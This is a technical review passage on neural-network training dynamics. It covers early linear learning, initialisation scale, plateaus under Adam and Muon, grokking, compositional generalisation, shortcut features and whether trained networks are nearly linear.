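Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, explained early linear learning in a way that does not depend on small pre-activations. They studied the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x/√d)

with m hidden units and d inputs. The incoming weights start with variance 1, so the factor 1/√d gives pre-activations of order one for standardised inputs. The hidden units start in cancelling pairs, so the initial output is zero.

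The explanation uses the tangent kernel, which measures how strongly an update made for one example changes the output on another. If only the incoming weights train and every aⱼ is +1 or −1, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (x·x′/d) × average over units of σ′(zⱼ)σ′(zⱼ′)

where zⱼ and zⱼ′ are the pre-activations of unit j for the two inputs. With ReLU, the average is the share of units that are active on both inputs. If the inputs are at right angles, a random unit is active on each with probability ½, independently, so the share is ¼. The kernel is then a quarter of x·x′/d, which is the kernel of linear regression.

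Two random inputs with many independent components are nearly at right angles. With 100 components, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1, which raises the share of units active on both from 0.25 to about 0.266. With 10,000 components, the share is about 0.252. The kernel is therefore close to a linear one even though half the units are inactive on any input. The approximation improves with the number of components and does not require the weights to shrink.

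The kernel also determines which patterns the network learns fastest. Linear patterns are faster to learn than single examples are to memorise, because all the examples contribute to the same d linear coefficients, while memorising one example depends mostly on that example alone. With 20,000 examples and 50 inputs, this ReLU kernel fits linear patterns about 400 times as fast as it memorises single examples. It also fits linear patterns faster than products of inputs, by a factor that grows with d.

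Hu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the network stays close to a linear model for d·log d/η steps, up to a constant factor, where d is the input dimension and η is the step size. For well-conditioned data, this is long enough for the linear model to come near its best fit. The theorem covers common activations, including tanh and ReLU, and any bounded targets. It requires the numbers of examples and hidden units to exceed d by a factor of a modest power of d, so the network need not be extremely wide. The network may leave the lazy regime later in training.

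The theorem assumes high-dimensional inputs whose components are independent after a linear transformation, and photographs do not satisfy this assumption. If training changes the outgoing weights too, a ReLU network may also use the length of the input vector, which is a nonlinear feature. The length hardly varies in high dimensions, but Hu and colleagues showed that a purely linear model approximates the network poorly when the target depends on the length.

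One test of the prediction used 50 normally distributed inputs and a network with 256 hidden units and an S-shaped activation. The network and the linear model had nearly identical losses for the first 1,000 steps and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test examples. The network then kept improving after the linear model had stopped. The early difference between them shrank as the number of inputs increased.

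Hu and colleagues found a similar result on real images, using networks with four hidden layers. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network to distinguish cats from horses in CIFAR-10, after reducing each photograph to 192 numbers. Both networks followed a linear model for about 1,000 steps, which suggests that the effect extends beyond the theorem's assumptions.

### Separating the causes

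A linear start could come from small pre-activations, from the data and the kernel, or from both. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to vary the size of the pre-activations and the data independently. The table shows the expected results for a tanh network if only one cause applied.

| Pre-activations | Inputs | If only small pre-activations matter | If only the data and kernel matter |
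|---|---|---|---|
| Of order one | Many, nearly independent | Curvature from the start | Linear at first |
| Very small | Two | Linear at first | Curvature from the start |

Hu and colleagues tested the case in the first row and found a linear start. For the second row, the Taylor argument guarantees that the network starts nearly linear. Either cause is therefore enough on its own, and we can't tell from an early linear stage alone which one is at work. A bias-free ReLU network provides another test, because changing the scale of its weights doesn't change the shape of its initial function.

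The experiment should also control the size of the output. Small weights in every layer make both the pre-activations and the output small. A small output can produce a plateau even if the pre-activations are not small. Dividing the output by a constant changes how far the weights have to move without changing the initial pre-activations.

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied such a constant, γ, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They subtracted each network's initial output, so every run started with an output of zero, and trained with plain SGD on a fresh batch of data at every step. The models included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, as well as vision transformers.

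For small γ, the networks were lazy, and runs with different values of γ followed almost the same loss curve once the learning rate was adjusted. For large γ, the loss stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. During the first plateau, the hidden layers were already changing to fit the task.

A simple model explains both results. It is a chain of L layers that share one weight w, with input 1, target 1 and output

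(wᴸ − 1)/γ

The weight starts at 1 and must reach (1 + γ)^(1/L). In a five-layer chain, it grows by about 0.2% when γ = 0.01 and to about four times its initial value when γ = 1,000. The second case has a long plateau even though no weight starts near zero.

A larger learning rate can offset part of the delay. Atanasov and colleagues found that the plateau lasts about γ/η steps, while the largest stable learning rate grows like γ^(2/L). At that learning rate, the plateau lasts about γ^(1 − 2/L) steps. Making γ 100 times larger therefore makes the plateau about 16 times longer with five layers, but hardly any longer with two.

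In these units, Jacot and colleagues' scaling corresponds to γ = 1/√m, where m is the width, so γ is about 0.03 for a width of 1,000. The long plateaus appeared at γ far above 1, so they are not typical of networks with that scaling. The main experiments measured loss, accuracy and internal features, and did not test how closely a linear function of the inputs matched the network's outputs. They therefore show how output scale affects plateaus, but not whether it causes an early linear stage.

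Biases can also make ReLU networks behave linearly early in training. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) found in experiments that adding bias terms made ReLU networks in the rich regime learn much more like linear networks. The resemblance was temporary on nonlinear tasks, and it also appeared in image classification. It possibly arises because biases can shift a unit's corner towards or beyond the edge of the data. Results for bias-free ReLU networks may therefore not apply to ordinary ones.

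### Normalisation and shortcuts

Normalisation layers can remove the effect of the initialisation scale on the network's starting function. Batch normalisation replaces a pre-activation z by

(z − mean)/(standard deviation)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the current batch. Multiplying the incoming weights by 0.01 makes both the numerator and the denominator a hundred times smaller, so the result stays the same, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The activation then receives values of order one, however small the weights are.

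Many transformers instead normalise the signal before it enters a weight matrix. The weights still affect the pre-activation, but the signal does not keep shrinking from block to block. The pre-activation calculated earlier for typical language-model weights was about 0.63. At that value the GELU is 47% above its linear term, so the textbook's approximation is poor.

Residual connections remove much of the flatness near zero weights. In a plain chain with output a₁a₂⋯a_L and ten weights of 0.1, the derivative with respect to one weight is only 10⁻⁹. If every layer has a shortcut, the output becomes

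(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)⋯(1 + a_L)

and the same derivative is about 2.4. Such a network can start close to a linear function and still begin to learn at once. This requires the branches around the shortcuts to start weak, as they do in Fixup and ReZero.

### Why Adam can shorten a plateau

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If all the gradients become a thousand times smaller, the numerator and denominator do too, so the step hardly changes. Plain gradient descent would take steps a thousand times smaller.

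The difference is large near a saddle. The example here is a chain of two or three equal weights trained to have a product of 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows how many steps the product takes to reach ½ under gradient descent and under an idealised version of Adam that changes each weight by exactly 0.001 per step.

| Weights in the chain | Starting value of each | Gradient descent | Fixed-size steps |
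|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4,600 | 700 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 9,200 | 710 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99,000 | 780 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10 million | 790 |

With fixed-size steps, the starting value has almost no effect on how long the product takes to reach ½. Real Adam differs somewhat because its running averages lag behind the current gradient. Its denominator also contains a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, which makes Adam's steps smaller when the gradients are that small, as they are at the start of the last example.

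Adam helps less when the gradient signal is weak compared with the noise from random batches, because the noise then determines the denominator of Adam's update and most of each step is random. Targets with a large leap have long plateaus because their gradient signal is this weak, so the plateaus may remain even with Adam.

### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes a momentum average of the matrix's gradients and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1, so strong and weak directions in the gradient get updates of about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V4 as a language model trained with Muon.

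For two-layer linear networks, they describe how a simplified Muon without momentum behaves. Gradient flow from small weights learns singular modes from strongest to weakest, but this version of Muon grows all modes at the same speed, so the weakest finishes first. A mode of strength s takes a time proportional to √s. If each layer's contribution grows by 1 per unit of time, the modes of strength 1 and 3 in the earlier example finish at times 1 and about 1.7. The network never pauses at the saddle where it has learned only the stronger mode.

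Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in linear attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and simplified Muon learns all heads together. Muon therefore lacks gradient descent's simplicity bias, as measured by the number of modes or heads in use at each stage. A near-zero start is not enough to make a network learn in stages if the optimiser removes the differences in growth rate.

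One experiment compared full Muon with SGD on a convolutional network, using MNIST images with an added pixel whose position also revealed the digit. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the handwritten digit for much longer, while the one trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier. When the pixel was faint, SGD gave higher accuracy on images without it. When the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better, because the SGD network then learned the pixel first. Learning features one at a time helps in this task only if the stronger feature is the useful one.

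A second test used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations that shared a hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs, although the same rule applied to all 49. SGD learned the shared rule, while simplified Muon fitted the trained pairs and failed on the others.

### How quickly networks forget their starting scale

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how long the starting scale matters in networks with batch normalisation. They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 25 different scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten random starts at each scale. For each optimiser, they recorded the spread, meaning the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

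With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initialization scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale. Under the same conditions, test accuracy varied across scales by 4.3 percentage points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon.

Normalisation may be one reason for this contrast. If it cancels the scale of a layer's weights, multiplying them by c leaves the function unchanged but makes the gradient c times smaller. An SGD step is then c² times smaller relative to the weights. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 makes the relative step 625 times smaller. Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so its relative step becomes only 25 times smaller. In these layers, a large initial scale therefore acts mainly like a low learning rate and does not make the starting function more nonlinear.

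Extending the low-rate SGD runs from 300 to 5,000 passes left the spread almost unchanged. Das and colleagues propose that forgetting through the noise and finite steps of SGD depends on the sum of η²/b over all steps, where b is the batch size. For a fixed number of passes and the same schedule, this sum is proportional to η²/b², because larger batches also mean fewer steps. Their results largely follow the order this sum predicts.

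| Initial learning rate | Batch size | Relative total of η²/b | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 points |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 points |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 points |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 points |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 points |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 points |

Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 raises the total only about 17-fold, which helps explain why it had so little effect.

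Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, erases the starting scale more directly. Das and colleagues reduced the spread to 0.3 points with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.01. Over 300 passes through the training data, with batches of 128 and a gradually falling learning rate, decay alone would shrink the starting weights to about 0.3% of their initial size.

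With a well-tuned SGD recipe, networks that started at different scales all reached 94.2% accuracy, to within rounding. The recipe used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the training images. The experiments cover one image data set and use accuracy to measure whether the effect of the initial scale disappears, so the networks may still differ in the examples they get wrong.

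## What the starting weights tell us about a trained model

If a network started out simple and became more complex in a known order, we might be able to infer from that history what the trained network is like inside. The argument for this has three premises.

1. Training began with weights near zero.
2. The network learned simple functions first.
3. Later training preserved what the network had learned first.
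4. The trained network is therefore a simple core with later corrections.

Each premise is true of some networks and false of others. The conclusion can fail even when all three premises hold.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is false for most practical networks if "near zero" refers to pre-activations, because the LeCun, Glorot and He rules keep those at order one. The final weights are also poor evidence of how training began. When Das and colleagues trained image networks with plain SGD and a low learning rate, larger starting weights led to larger final weights. With Adam or Muon, however, the final weights were similar in size even when the starting scales were very different. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models with 180 million parameters. Models that started with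 smaller weights also ended with smaller weights under little or no weight decay, but with strong decay the final weights were all similar in size.

In the two-weight network f(x) = awx, gradient flow without weight decay conserves a² − w², so the trained weights keep the initial value of this difference. Das and colleagues proved that weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference by a factor of e^(−2λt) after time t. With λ = 0.01, less than 2% of it remains after 200 units of time. If the two layers of a trained network are balanced, they may have started that way, or weight decay may have balanced them.

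The second premise has more support, but whether it holds depends on the optimiser and on how simplicity is measured. Simplified Muon, for example, learns all the modes of a linear network together. Even if a network learned simple structure first, it didn't necessarily start with small weights, since high-dimensional data can produce an early linear stage without them.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed, though two studies found that the early stage had lasting effects. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks kept what they had learned in their linear stage. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) reports that the groups of hidden units that form early in training mostly last until the end, apart from a few that split.

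A counterexample comes from Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Their target was purely quadratic, y = ½(β·x)², and their hidden units used the activation z + (ε/2)z². The output of such a network is the sum of a linear part and a quadratic part:

f(x) = α·(w̄·x) + (αε/2) · average of (wⱼ·x)²

Here w̄ is the average of the hidden units' weight vectors and α is a fixed output factor. When there are many inputs, training under the starting tangent kernel fits linear functions much faster than quadratic ones. The network therefore first fitted its few training examples partly with a linear function, although the target has no linear part, and its test error rose. Later, the weight vectors turned towards β, the quadratic part fitted the data, and the linear part shrank. A perfect solution requires w̄ = 0, so training has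 to remove the linear part that the network learned first.

The two results are compatible. The linear rule in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments also worked on new images, so further training was unlikely to remove it. In the quadratic task, the linear rule helped only on the training examples.

Even if the linear function learned early in training survives, the trained weights don't show how to separate it from later corrections. For example, ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus |x|/2, but it also equals x plus ReLU(−x), so either x/2 or x could be taken as the early function. Finding out which function the network learned first requires copies of the network saved during training.

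### Composing rules or copying answers

Initialisation scale can affect how a network extends its training data to new cases. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, tested this with four symbols that stand for operations on a number x:

| Symbol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | x + 5 | x + 1 | x − 2 | x − 8 |

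The training sequences contained pairs of symbols, which stood for operations to be applied one after the other. Fourteen of the 16 possible pairs had the correct answer. The pair (3, 4) had the answer x − 6 instead of x − 10, and the pair (4, 3) did not appear in training. For x = 50, a transformer that composes the two operations gives 40 for the unseen pair, while one that copies the answer for (3, 4) gives 44.

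The starting weights in each layer had standard deviation n^(−γ), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. A γ of 0.5 matches the LeCun rule, and a larger γ means smaller weights. With 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. Models tended to compose when their starting weights were small and to copy when they were larger. With still larger weights, deep models did badly even on the pairs they were trained on. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, an early language model architecture, over a narrower range of γ.

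In two-layer transformers that copied, the first layer combined the two symbols, giving (3, 4) and (4, 3) similar representations, and the second layer combined the result with the number. In those that composed, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer merged the results. The weights that form attention queries also condensed in the composing models. Composing requires only four operations, whereas treating each unordered pair as its own rule requires ten.

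Copying is not simply a mistake here, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two solutions as reasoning and memorising. Applying additions and subtractions in either order gives the same result, so swapping the symbols changes no answer in the training data. The rule "order does not matter" fits all 15 training pairs, while composition fits only 14. The experiment therefore shows that the initialisation scale affects which rule the model extends beyond the training data, but not which answer is right.

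The method also limits what the results show about typical training runs. For each random seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and recorded the best accuracy under each interpretation, so their maps show which solution a model can reach at some learning rate. The researchers also found that raising the learning rate or weight decay within a certain range encouraged composition.

On more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues changed the initialisation scale and weight decay together. One task was COGS, which tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. With 20,000 training examples, models trained with either setting exceeded 99% accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kind, but those with small initial weights and strong weight decay did much better on new combinations. Because both factors changed, the test does not show how much of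 this difference comes from the starting weights.

The same problem affects the largest follow-up. Hang and colleagues trained language models on up to a trillion tokens, with these results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model size | Larger start, weaker decay | Smaller start, stronger decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 21.8% | 40.2% |
| 2.4 billion parameters | 52.8% | 63.8% |

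Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the gains were 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points. In the larger model, γ rose only from 0.5 to 0.58, which makes the starting weights about 1.8 times smaller for a layer with 2,048 inputs. The weight decay coefficient rose tenfold, so most of the improvement could come from the stronger decay. In separate tests with 180-million-parameter models, the researchers varied both settings over a grid, and scores tended to be higher with smaller starting weights and stronger decay. Small starting weights also made training less stable in larger models, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model needed extra normalisation.

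*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) investigates the mechanism behind this preference. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) adds that strengthening the preference may partly reduce a model's ability to memorise. That would be a disadvantage for a language model, which has to store many facts that can't be derived from a general rule.

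### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in test performance long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks. It conflicts with the idea that networks learn simple solutions first, if "simple" means a compact rule, because the network memorises its examples before it learns the rule.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking deliberately by enlarging the starting weights. In one experiment, a tanh network learned to imitate another tanh network from 100 examples. The result depended on weight decay as well as the initialisation scale.

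| Starting weights | Weight decay | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard size | 0, 0.03 or 1 | Good early in training |
| Twice the standard size | 0 | Poor throughout |
| Twice the standard size | 0.03 | Good only after a long delay |
| Twice the standard size | 1 | Good after a shorter delay |

Their explanation is that large weights allow many solutions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds one of these nearby, and its training gradient almost vanishes. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights. If their total size starts at w₀ and good solutions lie near a smaller size w_c, the delay is about

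t = ln(w₀/w_c)/λ

where λ is the strength of the decay. For a start twice as large as w_c, the delay is about 0.7 for λ = 1 and 23 for λ = 0.03. The number of steps to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, as the formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues also produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but only under unusual conditions. For MNIST, they enlarged the starting weights and used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. For the reviews, they used 1,000 examples and starting weights six times the standard size, and grokking was weak. Larger data sets reduced or removed the effect, because they leave a network fewer ways to fit the training data without also fitting new examples.

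But falling weights cannot explain every case of grokking. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to add numbers modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew. They propose that grokking occurs when a network first fits its training data in the lazy regime and learns useful features later. Large starting weights cause the delay because they make early training lazier.

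Researchers tested this idea by varying the output factor α instead of the starting weights. For a two-layer network, doubling every starting weight has roughly the same effect on laziness as multiplying the output by four. Reducing α made grokking disappear on MNIST, even though the starting weights were as large as before.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained the same network on different targets. They sorted the patterns in the starting tangent kernel from fastest to slowest to learn and used one at a time as the target. With the first pattern, training and test error fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised from the available data. Delayed generalisation therefore requires a task for which the starting features are poorly suited, but with enough data to generalise once better features form.

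Other work supports this account in simple settings. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as moving quickly toward the lazy solution, then drifting slowly to the rich one. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying layered linear models first, treats grokking as the result of badly chosen initialization. On this view, smaller starting weights or larger targets should remove the delay in generalization.

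This account is less certain for transformers. Kumar and colleagues also removed grokking in a one-layer transformer by reducing α. They divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early speed of training the same. That scaling works for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but the transformer was trained with a different loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. AdamW's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so raising α from 1 to 10 under this rule makes each step about 100 times smaller and weakens the weight decay per step by the same factor.

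Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, tested the effect of this adjustment. A larger α delayed grokking with the adjustment, but a smaller α delayed it when the learning rate was constant, so the output factor α was not a reliable measure of laziness in their experiments. They also found that features changed throughout training, including before test performance improved, which does not fit a clean switch from lazy to rich training.

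The starting weights are one of several influences on when a transformer groks. The architecture also affected the delay. Of the arrangements Singh and colleagues compared, normalising only the inputs to the transformer's feed-forward layers led to the fastest generalisation. When only the inputs to the attention queries and keys were normalised, the model did not generalise within 10,000 passes through the data.

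The role of weight size in grokking, or delayed generalisation, remains in dispute. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between the two as unclear. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this link by rescaling a network's weights to a fixed total size after every training step. The network grokked at every size in the main range they tested, but each 10% increase in size roughly doubled the delay. Rescaling the weights only once changed the delay by at most about 15%, because training soon undid the change. This suggests that a lasting difference in weight size matters more than a brief one. However, the evidence comes from a single recent preprint on small networks, and the pattern changed when the network had normalisation layers.

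### Are large starting weights harmful?

The textbook's fourth claim is that large starting weights often lead to poor solutions. Many of these experiments support it, but they also show when the harm is temporary or avoidable. In the imitation task, large starting weights caused permanent failure without weight decay but only a delay with it. In the image networks of Das and colleagues, a well-tuned recipe removed the disadvantage of large starting weights.

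Large starting weights can lead training to a solution that generalizes poorly, or they can keep training from working. The nine-layer networks of Das and colleagues still fitted their training data when started from large weights, but they did poorly on new images. Networks with 56 and 110 layers increasingly failed to fit even the training data.

Das and colleagues also found that training methods that preserved the influence of the starting weights gave results that depended heavily on the scale of those weights, while methods that erased this influence generalised well from every scale. This weakens the argument that a simple start leads to a simple trained model. If a well-trained network of this kind is simple, that is probably due more to weight decay and the noise of SGD than to the starting weights. The balance may differ in large language models, which they did not test.

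### One function, several representations

So far, the question has been which function a network computes. Researchers who want to understand its internal features face a further difficulty, because networks that compute the same function can have different hidden activations. In a linear network with two layers, any invertible matrix G gives

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

Inserting G changes every hidden activation but no output. In 2025, Braun, Grant and Saxe studied how networks that compute the same function can have different internal representations.

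Suppose a network has to copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, to two outputs. In one version, the hidden units contain x₁ and x₂. In another, they contain 10x₁ and 0.1x₂, and outgoing weights of 0.1 and 10 undo the scaling. Each input accounts for half of the hidden variance in the first version, but x₁ accounts for 99.99% of it in the second. If we judged importance by hidden variance, we would conclude that x₂ barely matters in the second version, even though the network copies both inputs perfectly.

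The starting weights can determine which version training produces. Gradient flow conserves a² − w² for each hidden unit, so a small, balanced start leads to the first version if each unit handles one input. The second version requires an unbalanced start. In this case, the representation contains information about the starting weights that the function does not, at least until weight decay removes it.

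Hidden variance can also differ from importance when the initial weights are small and balanced. Suppose the first input has variance 4 and its target is ½x₁, while the second has variance 1 and its target is x₂. Both targets have variance 1, so they matter equally to the loss. Near the origin, the weights for each target grow at a rate equal to the covariance between input and target, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The network therefore learns the first target sooner. At the end of training, the squared incoming weights are ½ and 1, so the hidden variances are 2 and 1. The first target accounts for two thirds of the hidden variance but only half of the output variance.

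In this example, the covariance between input and target sets both the learning speed and the final hidden variance, so early learning does not itself cause the larger share. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that features can take up more of a network's representation because they are simpler or because the network learned them earlier. A feature may therefore be large in the hidden activations because it was easy to learn or learned early, so researchers need a separate test of how much the output depends on it, such as removing the feature and measuring the change in the output.

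### Shortcuts and unfinished features

Learning simple features first is harmful when one of them is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. Photographs of water birds, for instance, often have water in the background, so a classifier can do well in training by recognising water. Once the shortcut fits the training data, little error remains to drive the learning of a better feature.

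The diagonal linear model of Woodworth and colleagues shows how the scale of the starting weights affects reliance on a shortcut. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, the trained coefficients are about (0.40, 0.80) from a large start and (0.01, 0.995) from a small one. Suppose the second input is a shortcut that is missing when the model is used, while the correct answer stays at 2. The model then receives (1, 0) and outputs 0.40 after a large start and 0.01 after a small one. Both outputs are poor, but the small start leaves the model with almost no weight on the reliable first input. A bias toward sparse solutions reduces the data needed in one task, but here it makes the model more fragile.

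The ReLU networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* also rely almost entirely on one linear input, and more training on the same data is unlikely to change this.

New data may provide a reason. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe a model. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, with total cost

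C = (bits to describe the model) + N × (extra bits per example)

where N is the number of examples. The second term measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. A simple model has a low fixed cost, while an accurate one has a low cost per example. The figures in this table are invented to show how the best choice changes with N.

| Model | Fixed cost | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when N is |
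|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.5 | Below 2,250 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,250 to 40,000 |
| Shape plus clues to where the photograph was taken | 5,000 | 0 | Above 40,000 |

More training data helps at first, because it justifies the extra complexity of using the shape. Beyond a second threshold, more data can hurt, because the model that is most accurate on the training data uses clues that may mislead in a new place. A preference for simplicity therefore encourages the first shortcut but protects against the more complicated one.

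Marty and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST digits with two added features: a colour that partly predicted the label, and small watermarks that a network could exploit only by memorising many patterns. They report that networks moved between features in the same order as the best compressor. The theory concerns the amount of data and does not include the starting weights or the time spent on a plateau.

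A separate problem is that training may stop while a useful feature is still on its plateau. In the two-layer linear example with modes of strength 3 and 1, starting from 0.0001, the first mode is complete by time 3, but the second has reached only 4% of its final strength. The loss is about 0.46, close to the plateau value of 0.5, so training could appear to have finished. If it stopped then, the network would lack a feature that it would have learned by time 7.

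A network on a plateau needs more training or a different optimiser, while one that relies on a shortcut needs data in which the shortcut fails.

### When an imperfect fit is better

If the training targets contain noise, a network that fits them perfectly reproduces the noise, so a network that never fits them perfectly can be better. Boursier and Flammarion showed that a ReLU network with small starting weights can avoid a perfect fit by itself, even if it has enough hidden units to fit every example and trains indefinitely.

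Their targets are linear with added noise:

yₖ = β·xₖ + noise

The network has one hidden layer and no biases. Early in training, its hidden units settle on directions that depend on sums over the training examples. With few examples, accidental patterns in the noise can create many such directions. If the inputs are orthogonal, the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of examples. With many examples, the noise averages out and only a few directions remain. The wide network then behaves like a narrow one, which is too simple to fit the noise.

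Boursier and Flammarion proved that, above a threshold of about d³·log d examples for d inputs, training converges with high probability to

f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x)

β₊ and β₋ are the ordinary least squares estimates computed separately from the examples on each side of the plane β·x = 0. Both are close to β, so the function is almost linear. The optimisation threshold is the number of examples above which the network no longer fits the data perfectly.

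With 10 inputs and 10,000 examples, each estimate uses about 5,000 examples. According to standard regression theory, its average squared error on new data is only about 0.2% higher than the variance of the unavoidable noise. If a network fitted all 10,000 noisy targets exactly, its output would have to curve to pass through each one.

In this case, the whole argument from the starting weights to the trained model nearly works. Training begins near zero, the units form a simple arrangement early, and that arrangement lasts. But the proof requires that the inputs be symmetric around zero and stay away from the plane β·x = 0, that their variances be nearly equal, and that each outgoing weight start at least twice as large as the corresponding incoming vector. The target is also linear, so the simple solution happens to be the right one. If the target had a bend that the early arrangement could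 not represent, the same failure to fit the data would be a defect.

### Are trained networks almost linear?

Some researchers have suggested that trained networks are almost linear inside. They usually mean that a network represents a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence, as a direction in the space of its hidden activations. Moving the activations in that direction would strengthen the concept, and moving them in the opposite direction would weaken it. If this holds widely, simple methods could detect and change what a network represents, though the network's output could still be a nonlinear function of its inputs.

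Two ReLU units are enough to show the difference. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the target be their product. For these inputs,

x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

The product is exactly linear in the two hidden activations, but no linear function of the inputs can compute it. For any linear f, f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) equals f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1), whereas the product gives 2 for the first sum and −2 for the second.

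Transformers that add numbers modulo p provide a larger example. As Singh and colleagues explain, earlier analyses found that these models represent a number a by values such as sin(ωa) and cos(ωa). The models then combine the values for two numbers using identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

Each sine or cosine can have its own direction in the activations, so the representation is linear in the sense these researchers care about. But the calculation is nonlinear because it multiplies the values together.

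A direct test of whether a network's output is linear in its inputs is to compare f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y), after subtracting f(0) from each output. Checking only whether doubling the input doubles the output is not enough, because every bias-free ReLU network passes that check, including ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. This network fails the first test, since f(1) + f(−1) is 2 but f(0) is 0.

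Accuracy gives an indirect test of whether a trained network is nonlinear. On one of Nakkiran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tasks, the best linear classifier did only a little better than chance while a residual network did far better, so most of that network's success depends on its output being a nonlinear function of the input. A ReLU network is still exactly linear within each region where the same units are active, but this doesn't determine how its output changes from one image to another.

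Near-zero initial weights do not explain linear representations either. The Taylor argument applies to a smooth network's output before training, and it gives no reason to expect that a concept learned later will have its own direction. A more direct explanation is that each unit first computes a weighted sum of the activations below it, so later layers can easily use a feature that has its own direction.

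Finding a direction for a concept also does not prove that the network uses it. Before any training, a weighted sum of the activations in a wide layer of random ReLU units can already approximate many functions of the input, including the product x₁x₂. To show that a direction matters, researchers have to change the activations along it and check that the output changes as expected. Even then, a change that works at one size may fail at a larger one, because the larger change can switch ReLU units in later layers on or off.
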